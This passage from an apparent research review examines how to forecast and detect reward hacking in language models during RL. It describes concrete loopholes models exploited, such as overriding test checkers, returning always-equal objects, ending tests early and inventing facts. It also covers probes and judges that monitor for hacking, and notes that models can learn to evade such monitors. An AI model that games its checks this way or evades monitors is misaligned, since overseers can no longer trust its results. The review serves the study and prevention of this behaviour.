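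The method works well only if the copy reaches hacks by the same routes as the original. Suppose most of the original model's hacks follow an opening that the copy writes once in a million samples. Samples with that opening get a very large weight, which keeps the estimate right on average over many repetitions. But a few hundred samples will almost certainly include none of them, and the estimate will be far too low.

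Angell and colleagues made their copy by adding a steering vector that weakens refusal. They could keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities for each token, or by returning to the original model after the first few tokens. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. They could not check estimates as low as one in 7 million, because 10,000 ordinary samples would almost never contain such an event.

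### Reasoning interpolation

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, applied importance sampling to reward hacks with a method it calls reasoning interpolation. It used GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, and about 1,200 programming problems. Each problem had a flawed checker, and the prompt contained a hint about the flaw. An answer counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker and failed a sound one. The method has four steps:

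1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, leaving out any reasoning.
2. Let the copy reason before it answers. It still produced a working exploit in about 34% of cases, usually after reasoning about how to do so.
3. Take the first few words of that reasoning as a prefix, and let the original model continue from there.
4. Weight each resulting exploit by the prefix's probability under the model, divided by its probability under the copy.

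Because the first step does not train the copy's reasoning directly, that reasoning should still resemble the original model's. EleutherAI compared these prefixes with some from a fine-tuned copy of a different model, Qwen 3 8B, and some that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. Prefixes from the original model's own copy were far more probable under the original model. After 100 words of them, it exploited the checker 18.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the Qwen prefixes and 0.9% for Claude's.

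The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B on 14 types of exploit and followed its use of other types at successive checkpoints. They compared the estimates with the rates in ordinary samples:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
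| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were roughly two to five orders of magnitude too low. They also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the real rate was rising, and later exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. A few heavily weighted samples can move an estimate that much. For a run as long as Wong and colleagues', the first estimate would imply almost no chance of a single exploit, whereas the measured rate would imply about 15 exploits, so a low estimate is no reason to expect few exploits.

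### Predicting which exploits emerge

EleutherAI got better results from the trend in the estimates than from their size. For each type of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the chance that a type that passed 10% is ranked above one that didn't, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

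| Method | AUC by about step 5 | AUC by about step 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes from the model's own copy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prefixes from a copy of Qwen | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Prefixes written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

These figures come from only 6 positive and 10 negative cases. All six positives came from the model trained on exploits, while eight of the negatives came from control training on unrelated data. A score that separated the two kinds of training, but ranked the exploit-trained model's exploit types at random, would on average correctly rank the 48 pairs that compare the two kinds of training and half of the other 12, for an AUC of exactly 0.90. The only further evidence from the perfect AUC at the later cutoff is that two slow types ranked below six fast ones. EleutherAI acknowledges that the negatives were too easy and that two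 hard ones are too few for a firm conclusion.

The table also omits the simplest baseline, the trend in ordinary samples. The measured exploit rate rose tenfold between the first two checkpoints, so counting exploits might have worked well too. But for four exploit types, importance sampling gave a signal before checkpoint 25, when ordinary samples still contained no examples. The early estimates for these four were only slightly lower than for types that emerged sooner, so they would have been a poor guide to the order in which the types emerged.

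EleutherAI used SFT on exploits instead of RL, mainly because it was faster and more predictable. SFT supplies the exploits that a model under RL would have to find, so using it removes much of what a forecaster has to predict.

The estimates were probably so low because prefixes about exploiting the checker cannot find exploits that arise by accident. Most early exploits apparently began as ordinary attempts that produced bad code which happened to fool the checker. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits in ordinary samples had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with only 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44.

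Accidental reward hacks may matter more than deliberate ones for forecasting what RL will amplify. Outcome-based RL rewards a failed attempt that happens to score well just as much as a planned hack, so accidents could supply the first examples for it to reinforce. Deliberate reasoning may become a useful warning somewhat later, since *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that reasoning about the proxy reward appears before hacking becomes sustained.

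### Searching with the original model

A copy trained on known exploits is also likely to miss unfamiliar ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no copy. The original model generates many responses in parallel. The method pauses generation at intervals and gives more continuations to the partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

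Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them look promising. The method might replace these two with 50 copies and reduce the other 98 to 50. The promising group keeps its total weight of 2%, so each copy has a weight of 0.04%. If five of those copies end in the event and no other response does, the estimate is 0.2%. Choosing the groups poorly makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate stays correct on average because the original model generates every word.

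Early in a response, the text may give little sign of how it will end, so Liu and colleagues group partial responses by their activations at first and by a scoring model later. In one test, a tiny story-writing model produced toxic stories at a rate of about $1.24\times10^{-5}$. Averaged over 40 runs, the best activation-based versions of the method came within 5% of this rate, while grouping by score alone overestimated it by about 50%. Even so, the best version still needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, and single runs could be far off.

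The weighted method's advantage over an altered copy was clearer when the researchers widened the definition of a toxic story after drawing the samples. Reused samples from two methods that rely on a copy or another altered distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the original, narrower event. The weighted method's estimates stayed within about 2% when it used activations. A forecaster would face the same problem after discovering a new type of hack. Nobody has yet reported using the weighted method on reward hacks, and it still needs a scoring model that can recognise one.

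### What makes a planted hack take off

Knowing exactly how often a model produces a hack before RL would not be enough to predict whether RL will amplify it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments on this question, in which the company planted harmless hacks. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward favoured a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

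| Hidden word | Share of responses before RL | Steps until half of responses contain it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Copper" began 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long. This is close to the square-root rule for a trick that itself creates most of the spread in rewards. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long, as the 1/π rule predicts once most groups contain no success. The fit is only rough because the starting rates are uncertain. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of hits in 640 responses. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" had just one hit, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

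Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to emerge, and that rarer ones just take longer. But even "Tuesday" was more common at its measured rate than the trick in Qwen 3 4B. It would have appeared about 20 times in the run even if that rate had never increased. The experiment shows that a hack this rare can become common, but not that every possible hack will within a realistic run. Lyu and colleagues saw no hacking in three 300-step runs without planted examples.

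The difficulty of the intended task also affects how quickly the hack spreads. In other runs, the model had to write text that met up to nine requirements, and the hidden word was "silver". The hack reached half of the responses in 38 steps when the visible reward required meeting every requirement, which the model almost never did. It took 47 steps when the only requirement was one the model always met, and 77 when partial credit for seven requirements left room for steady improvement. When every attempt gets the same visible score, the hidden word alone determines which attempts are above average.

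Attempts to block the hack could speed it up. An instruction not to write about metals made the hack take off earlier, at step 41 instead of 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model and at step 53 instead of 66 in a 3-billion-parameter one. Mentioning metals in the prompt may have made related words, including "silver", more likely. Differences this small could also be partly due to chance, since take-off times vary between runs with the same settings.

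### Forecasts recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues tested a rule for predicting which of several loopholes a model will exploit first. The only reward came from a language model that graded answers to mathematics problems. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per step, an answer that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns reward about three times per step. They call this number its exposure.

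The empty answers occurred too rarely on their own for the experiment, so the researchers added them to the SFT data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. Hacking rose sharply in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first answer to rise was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which answer would rise first in six of these runs, and the model's starting rate alone did so in two.

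In ten further runs, they recorded their predictions before training. Six runs used pairs of planted answers chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler measures, and exposure was right in all six. In the other four, they blocked one answer by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. All nine correctly predicted exploits also took off within the forecast range of steps, although six of them did so about a third earlier than the central prediction.

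In the one failure, the judge accepted the predicted empty answer 30% of the time. But it also accepted 26% of the model's responses overall, so the empty answer had almost no advantage over the rest. A better score subtracts the average acceptance rate before multiplying by the hack's frequency:

$$\text{score} = \hat{p}\,\frac{f-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is how often the model writes the empty answer, $f$ is how often the judge accepts it, and $q_0$ is how often the judge accepts the model's responses in general. For a rare hack, this expression nearly equals prevalence times selective advantage in the Beam equation. The time to take-off also followed the 1/π rule, roughly halving when exposure doubled.

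The same comparison explains why hacking became common only on hard problems. The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and almost two-thirds on easy ones, so switching to an empty answer could raise the reward much more on hard problems. In Prime Intellect's runs, by contrast, an easy task did not prevent hacking, because the model could complete the task and add the hidden word for extra reward. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a model would use a hack instead of doing the task or in addition to it.

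The natural hacks were far from taking off. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the model would have earned fewer than 0.03 such rewards per step. In the main runs, the model earned at least 234 rewards from each exploit before take-off. At the natural rate, without growth, that would take more than 8,000 steps. The forecasts also cover only the first loophole. In several runs, a second kind of empty answer, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first.

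In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the timing of hacking with a simulator instead of a formula. For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other response, and updates them after each simulated batch. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with the same kind of test-overriding loophole that Wong and colleagues used, then predicted when hacking would reach half of all attempts under eight training recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B.

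The predicted median times were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the real ones was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, presumably because timing varies so much that five runs give a noisy median. A higher starting rate did not always lead to earlier hacking. Four orders of the problems that the researchers chose using the simulator delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. But Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to runs in which this hack had already spread, so developers cannot use it to predict a hack that nobody has seen.

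### What a model can do and what training can add

Elicitation means trying to draw a behaviour out of a model with special prompts or extra training, and it can reveal abilities that ordinary samples miss. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tests elicitation methods on models built to have a known hidden skill. SFT trains each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a weak model's answers otherwise. Researchers then try to recover the skill without the password. But RL can amplify a hidden skill only if the model sometimes uses it on the training prompts.

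In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed training a second model to search for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. If the behaviour is very rare, the searching model almost never succeeds and has little to learn from. Sarah Schwettmann of the non-profit laboratory Transluce describes a way round this problem in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Transluce samples from a separate model that shows the behaviour more often, and uses those samples to calculate a lower bound on how strongly the target model tends towards it. This propensity bound can improve before the target model shows the behaviour, so the searching model gets feedback much sooner.

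These bounds work because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average. If two samples contribute $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-6}$ to an importance-sampling estimate, their ordinary average is about $5\times10^{-3}$. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives $10^{-4}$, which is lower but depends less on a single large value.

Transluce has trained models to write realistic prompts that elicit specified behaviours from several open models, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. These prompts show how a model will respond to the right input, but forecasting the effects of RL also requires estimating how often similar prompts will appear in training. If a prompt produces a hack in 20% of responses but only one training problem in 100,000 resembles it, such problems would produce two hacks per million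 attempts.

Elicitation by fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because it may create the tendency it is supposed to reveal. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the code that checked their answers, so a model could earn reward by altering the checker or the puzzle. Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks, before applying RL.

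After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. RL then raised the rate to over 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack from RL alone. When the researchers removed the hacks, fewer than 200 examples, from the fine-tuning data, the same RL left Qwen's rate near zero. Predicting that the original model would hack because a copy fine-tuned on hacks did so would therefore have been wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, stayed near zero even with the hacks in its fine-tuning data.

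The examples may also have influenced which hack the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on hacks, almost always overrode the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from RL alone, changed the puzzle. Watching only for an elicited hack could therefore miss the one that RL alone would produce, although the models' difference in size might also explain why their hacks differed.

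Importance sampling partly deals with this problem. It uses the altered copy only to suggest prefixes and weights them by their probability under the original model, so a hack that only the copy would produce gets a tiny weight. An estimate supported by many samples could serve as a warning, but the forecaster would still have to convert the estimated rate into the expected number of successful groups and check that the hack earns more reward than the alternatives.

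The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would make a good test of these methods. Both start RL with a hacking rate near zero, so a small sample might not distinguish them. After RL, however, one hacks almost every time and the other almost never. If the methods gave clearly different estimates of the hack's probability for the two versions before RL, they would provide information that ordinary sampling had missed.

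## Probes in the first steps of training

When two checkpoints look alike before RL, a developer can start training and watch for warning signs before a hack becomes common. Such a warning would come from the training run rather than the starting model, but at step 50 of a long run it would still save most of the compute and leave time to repair the reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for such signs by tracking what a coding model learned about its tests before it began to exploit them regularly.

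### What a model learns about its tests

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the test set was incomplete and had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, end the test process early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The prompt contained only the problem. The researchers also used a complete test set, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs worked. They counted an attempt as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

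Beigi and colleagues looked for three abilities: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong program could pass. Suppose the task is to sort a list and the program returns the always-equal object. A model with all three abilities can tell that the program doesn't sort the list, predict that the tests will accept it, and explain that it passes because the object counts as equal to the expected answer. The researchers call this combination PRIME, from the initials of their title. A model could use the same knowledge to write programs that pass the tests and also work, so PRIME is not harmful in itself.

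The researchers measured each ability in three ways. First, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reasoning that the model wrote during training and scored it from 0 to 5 for signs of each ability. Second, at each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a set of programs, asked it a direct question about each ability, and had the same two judges score the answers. Third, they recorded the model's activations at the end of each question, just before it began to answer. The programs were the same at every checkpoint, so a change in the answers or activations reflected a change in the model.

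The main forecast uses the direct questions. The PRIME score is the share of hacked programs in the fixed set for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three abilities. If the answers met this standard on 70 of 200 hacked programs, the score would be 0.35.

The model gave more loophole explanations in its answers to direct questions than in its written reasoning, which lacked about a third of the explanations found in the answers. But the questions also help the model. One asks whether the program could pass a limited set of tests despite being wrong, which invites the model to search for a loophole it might never have considered during training. A high score therefore shows what the model can explain when asked, which may be more than it uses when it writes programs.

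### Warning signs before sustained hacking

The three abilities appeared in a consistent order. The table gives the step at which each one passed a fixed threshold:

| Ability | In answers to direct questions | In activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining the loophole | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began near step 164, but the first hacks came earlier. In the paper's example of a sorting problem, the model returned the always-equal object at step 40 and treated this as a proper solution in its reasoning. By step 140, it wrote in its reasoning that the program did not sort the list but would pass the tests.

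The fixed set of hacks shows the same shift. At step 40, the model's reasoning defended 82% of them as correct and acknowledged 11% as wrong. At step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. The model seems to have come across hacks before it recognised them as hacks, which fits the accidental exploits that EleutherAI found. The outputs therefore contained evidence of hacking well before the model could reliably explain a loophole, and a simple search for always-equal objects might have detected it around step 40.

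A developer could also have had early warning of the hacking from a hidden test set. The share of attempts that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, while the share that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The two shares began to diverge about 60 steps before hacking became sustained.

To test whether PRIME adds anything to the current hack rate, the researchers took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking and grouped them by both measures. They then recorded how often the model hacked 20 steps later:

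| Hack rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

In the top row, checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but had high PRIME scores reached 37% within 20 steps. Low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time reached only 25%. The score also roughly predicted when sustained hacking would begin. The onset was at most about 20 steps away at a score of about 0.55, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and more than 60 steps away at 0.15.

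Every checkpoint in this comparison came from a run that later showed sustained hacking, and was taken before that hacking began. The table can therefore help predict when hacking will take off, but not whether it will, which a developer watching a new run does not know. The researchers also appear to have chosen the thresholds and measured the lead times on the same runs, so the timings still need to be tested on new runs.

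The comparison also leaves out the recent trend in hacking. Suppose two checkpoints both hack in 4% of attempts, but one has stayed at that rate for 50 steps while the other was at 1% ten steps ago. The trend alone suggests the rising one will soon hack more. PRIME scores also rise during training, so a high score may partly reflect how far training has progressed or that hacking is already accelerating. A fair baseline would use the step number and the last few hack rates, which take almost no extra compute to record.

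### When the reward changes

At about step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of attempts and its PRIME score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues copied the checkpoint and continued training the copies with different rewards. In three copies, they closed two loopholes and left one open. Hacking moved to the open loophole, which accounted for 85–91% of hacks 60 steps later. The model's answers to direct questions about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its use increased, so these questions could help predict which hack will replace a blocked one.

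Another copy was rewarded based on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed above 0.7. In the original run, a score this high meant that sustained hacking was imminent or under way, but under the corrected reward it would have been a false alarm. A PRIME score measures whether a model has the knowledge to exploit its tests, so a forecaster still has to check whether exploiting them increases the reward. Using the attention heads that follow a user's hints to predict sycophancy has the same limitation.

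After 80 steps with the corrected reward, the researchers restored the flawed one. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps from the start of training. They suggest that the model had kept its knowledge of the loopholes while it behaved well. However, it was still hacking in 3% of attempts. Under the Beam equation with a fixed selective advantage, a model that starts at 3% reaches 25% about seven times sooner than one that starts at 0.4%. If the original model started near 0.4%, the higher starting rate could explain the whole difference.

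Another copy would have allowed a better test. It received random rewards, and its PRIME score fell to about 0.15 while it continued to produce hack-like programs in 4–7% of attempts. If the researchers had restored the flawed reward for this copy too, they could have compared two copies with similar hack rates but very different PRIME scores. A slower return to hacking in the low-scoring copy would have been good evidence that the knowledge itself matters.

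Comparisons between models also show that greater knowledge doesn't always lead to more hacking. After RL, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a PRIME score of 0.82 and hacked in 48% of attempts, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slightly lower score, 0.78, but hacked in 65%. The researchers suggest that Llama's safety training partly suppressed the hacks. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%.

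The PRIME score also tracked emergent misalignment, accounting for 77% of the variation across checkpoints in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Both measures rise during training, which alone can produce a strong correlation. The researchers note that the PRIME score rose about 45 steps before misalignment did. But it passed their threshold near step 124, so misalignment rose at about the same time as sustained hacking. The hack rate might therefore have tracked misalignment just as well.

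### What the activations add

Beigi and colleagues found a direction for each ability by subtracting the step-200 checkpoint's average activations before low-scoring answers from those before high-scoring ones. On held-out examples, these directions separated high-scoring from low-scoring answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. Applying the directions to earlier checkpoints produced the onsets at steps 22, 43 and 96.

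These onsets came only four to seven steps before those in the model's answers. Such a short lead could disappear with a slightly different threshold, especially because activations and judges' scores have different scales. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the question, along directions fitted to predict how the judges would score the answer. This would save a developer very little effort compared with letting the model answer.

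The more serious problem is that the directions were computed at step 200, after the model had learned to hack, so a developer at step 22 would not have had them. One way around this is to freeze the directions from a finished run and apply them to a new run with another reward or model. Reading activations would be worth the effort if the directions gave earlier warnings there than the direct questions did. In a related check in the study, directions still worked on types of exploit that were left out when fitting them, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.86.

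An intervention gives better evidence that the directions matter to the model's behaviour. When the researchers removed all three from the activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Accuracy on coding tasks without a test harness fell only from 61% to 59%. But the model also wrote fewer partly correct programs that passed the incomplete tests, and more programs that failed. The directions therefore seem to affect how the model tries to satisfy tests in general. The intervention doesn't show how early the directions can predict hacking.

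The main run started from an instruction-tuned model, so its results do not show what can be read from a base model before RL. In a separate comparison, the researchers applied the same RL to base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The base versions ended with PRIME scores of 0.60 to 0.65 and the instruction-tuned versions with 0.68 to 0.82. Base models can evidently develop these abilities during RL, but end-of-training scores do not show whether a reading at step 0 would have predicted the outcome.

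### A shortcut direction computed before RL

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a direction without relying on hindsight. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts outside programming. In one pair, a worker whose employer counts closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs, and the resulting direction correctly separated the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

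They then used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems with the test-overriding loophole described earlier. When they recomputed the direction after training, it was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, both in models that had learned to hack and in models trained without the loophole. A developer could therefore compute this direction before RL and use it throughout the run.

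The average shortcut score of the models' attempts rose along with the hack rate, and it stayed flat when the loophole was closed. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested followed hacking less closely. But Wu and Tang did not show that the shortcut score rises before hacking does, so it has only been shown to detect hacking in progress. The direction by itself also cannot distinguish models that hack from models that do not, because it is the same in both. Forecasting hacking would require measuring whether attempts with higher shortcut scores earn more reward, as in the reward-weighted projection proposed earlier for persona vectors.

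The score was at least accurate enough to influence training. When the researchers reduced the reward of attempts with high shortcut scores, the final hack rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. They describe taking the score from the last token of the prompt, but this would give every attempt at the same problem the same score, and the penalty would have no effect. Presumably they took it from the response.

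The course of hacking in these runs would be hard to predict from one measurement. In about the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests made real checks and the models' programs failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly returned to solving the problems honestly. They then began to replace the tests with statements that only printed a success message, and successful hacking soon dominated. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

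To forecast correctly, a forecaster would have had to separate the two kinds of rewritten test before measuring them. Treated as one behaviour, rewritten tests were common at step 0 and poorly rewarded, so the Beam equation would have predicted a decline, which happened at first. But a test that only prints a message always passes, so this kind has a selective advantage however rare it is.

Whether hacking returned also depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. When given easier problems, Phi kept solving them correctly and never returned to hacking, although Llama still did. The researchers then limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. The lower they set the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. A shortcut's selective advantage can therefore grow during a run even if the shortcut itself does not change.

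Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar effect with Qwen3-4B and the same loophole in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The model learned to hack in all ten training runs on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, where hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Any warning system for a training run should therefore track the honest success rate, which the reward already provides in most runs.

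### Do probes beat reading the outputs?

A small GRPO experiment on arithmetic shows that a probe can be accurate but of little use. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a faulty checker that also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this loophole on its own. The experimenter then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

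A linear probe on the model's activations as it wrote separated hacked from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. But comparing each answer with the hint identified every hack without a probe, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, where it could have warned of a hack before the model wrote anything, the probe had an AUC of 0.565, little better than guessing.

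Probes should be more useful for subtler hacks, which a text check would miss. The experimenter tried to produce one by requiring at least four lines of working before the answer. The model could still have earned the reward by making up the working and copying the hint, but it learned to calculate properly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. In this task, RL could find only the hack that was obvious in the text, apparently because the disguised one was too rare to reinforce.

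This result is weak evidence about larger models, which might well invent convincing working. The experiment also used only one run per setting. Many tasks have no simple check like the comparison with the hint. If a reward depends on whether an essay is persuasive or a medical answer is sound, nobody can detect hacks by recalculating the answer.

Even in those cases, a probe may not detect more than the text shows. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions or reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Much of what a probe reads from activations may therefore summarise text that a person or another model could read directly.

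Activations and text features may work best together. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined probes on Qwen3-8B's activations with simple features of its finished code and tests. Averaged over problems, the combined monitor separated shortcuts from honest attempts with an AUC of 0.997. The researchers compared attempts at the same problem, so the monitor could not score well just by recognising problems that were easy to exploit. It took only about 8 milliseconds because it reused activations the model had already computed.

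Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor to detect attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeeded, and found that this improved detection considerably. It should also help with early warnings. A monitor trained only on successful hacks might have missed the failed attempts in the first ten steps of Wu and Tang's runs, when the models were already trying to change the tests.

Their data also show why such a monitor is hard to train before RL. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, so most of their examples come from prompts that explicitly permitted shortcuts. The monitor still worked on attempts made without that permission. But a shortcut that emerges during a long RL run may look quite different from one a model takes because the prompt allows it.

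Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether a monitor works on models it was not trained on. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions, and trained classifiers to tell the versions apart by their activations. They then applied the classifiers to versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data. The average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, so a monitor of this kind could in principle detect a growing tendency to hack before it is obvious in the text.

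The signal often appeared early in a response, but it was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. A signal early in a response does not show that the monitor would give a warning early in training. The models had also learned to hack by imitating examples, not through RL. Wilhelm and colleagues trained the classifiers to recognise which version of a model produced the text, so some of the signal may reflect differences between the two datasets that are unrelated to hacking.

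In one task from a recent study, Wong and colleagues used RL to reward Qwen3-4B for short biographies with many facts, and the model learned to invent facts. A probe they had trained on other data to recognise invented facts caught 68% of them in that data, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during RL. By contrast, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's detector, described earlier, caught every hack in a model trained with RL to exploit coding tests. A probe built in advance may work well only when the new hacks resemble its examples.

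Judges that read only the text did at least as well as the probe in these tests. After the researchers improved their monitors and training problems, penalties based on a judge reduced hacking in the biography task by 86 percentage points, while the best use of the probe reduced it by 9. In a medical task where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the judge and the probe each reduced hacking by 22 to 23 points. These results measure how well the monitors prevent hacking when used in training, which is harder than detecting it because a model can learn to evade a monitor that affects its reward. But they provide no evidence that activations reveal anything a good reader of the text would miss.

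The judges' accuracy before training was also a poor guide to their performance during RL. Four language models had similar accuracy as judges on a fixed test, but the more capable ones generally stayed more accurate as RL changed the trained model's answers. A developer choosing between a probe and a judge should therefore compare them on attempts from an actual RL run, even a short one.

### Predicting how a response will end

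Activations could have a clearer advantage before a behaviour appears in the text. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this within single responses. They studied four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a document.

To measure what a model was likely to do, the researchers stopped its response after each sentence and had it write the rest at least ten times. If it refused in seven of ten continuations, the probability of refusal at that point was 0.7. In one example, a model had a 70% chance of complying with a harmful request if it began its reasoning with "Okay", but 40% if it began with "Alright". The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence.

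On new prompts, the probes' predictions for behaviours in free text were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. For multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking wealth, the error was usually 0.2 to 0.3. The probes correctly predicted whether a behaviour was more likely than not in 64–91% of cases. They did better than guessing at random or always predicting the average. The main comparison did not include a language model reading the same unfinished response, so we can't tell how much of the prediction depends on the activations.

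Probes trained only on finished answers were much worse at predicting the outcome, especially early in the reasoning. They had learned to recognise a refusal or a flattering verdict once it appeared. Most hacking probes are trained on completed hacks, so when used to monitor RL, they may recognise a hack that has already occurred but miss the signs that the model is heading towards one.

Kortukov and colleagues also used their predictions to control the models. At each step, a model wrote ten possible next sentences, and a similar probe chose the one that made a behaviour most or least likely. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the rate of sycophantic verdicts from 70% to 94%, or lowered it to 14%. The predictions are evidently accurate enough to have a large effect when either outcome is possible. This was often the case, as both outcomes appeared for 23–88% of prompts, depending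 on the model and the behaviour.

None of these experiments followed a model through RL. A forecaster could try using such a probe on the starting checkpoint to estimate how often a behaviour occurs on each training prompt, without generating many full responses. That might work for sycophancy, which is often common before RL begins. But for a hack that starts at 0.09%, an error of 0.1 in the estimated rate would be more than a hundred times the actual rate. Methods designed for rare events, such as the reasoning interpolation that EleutherAI tested, are better suited to rare hacks.

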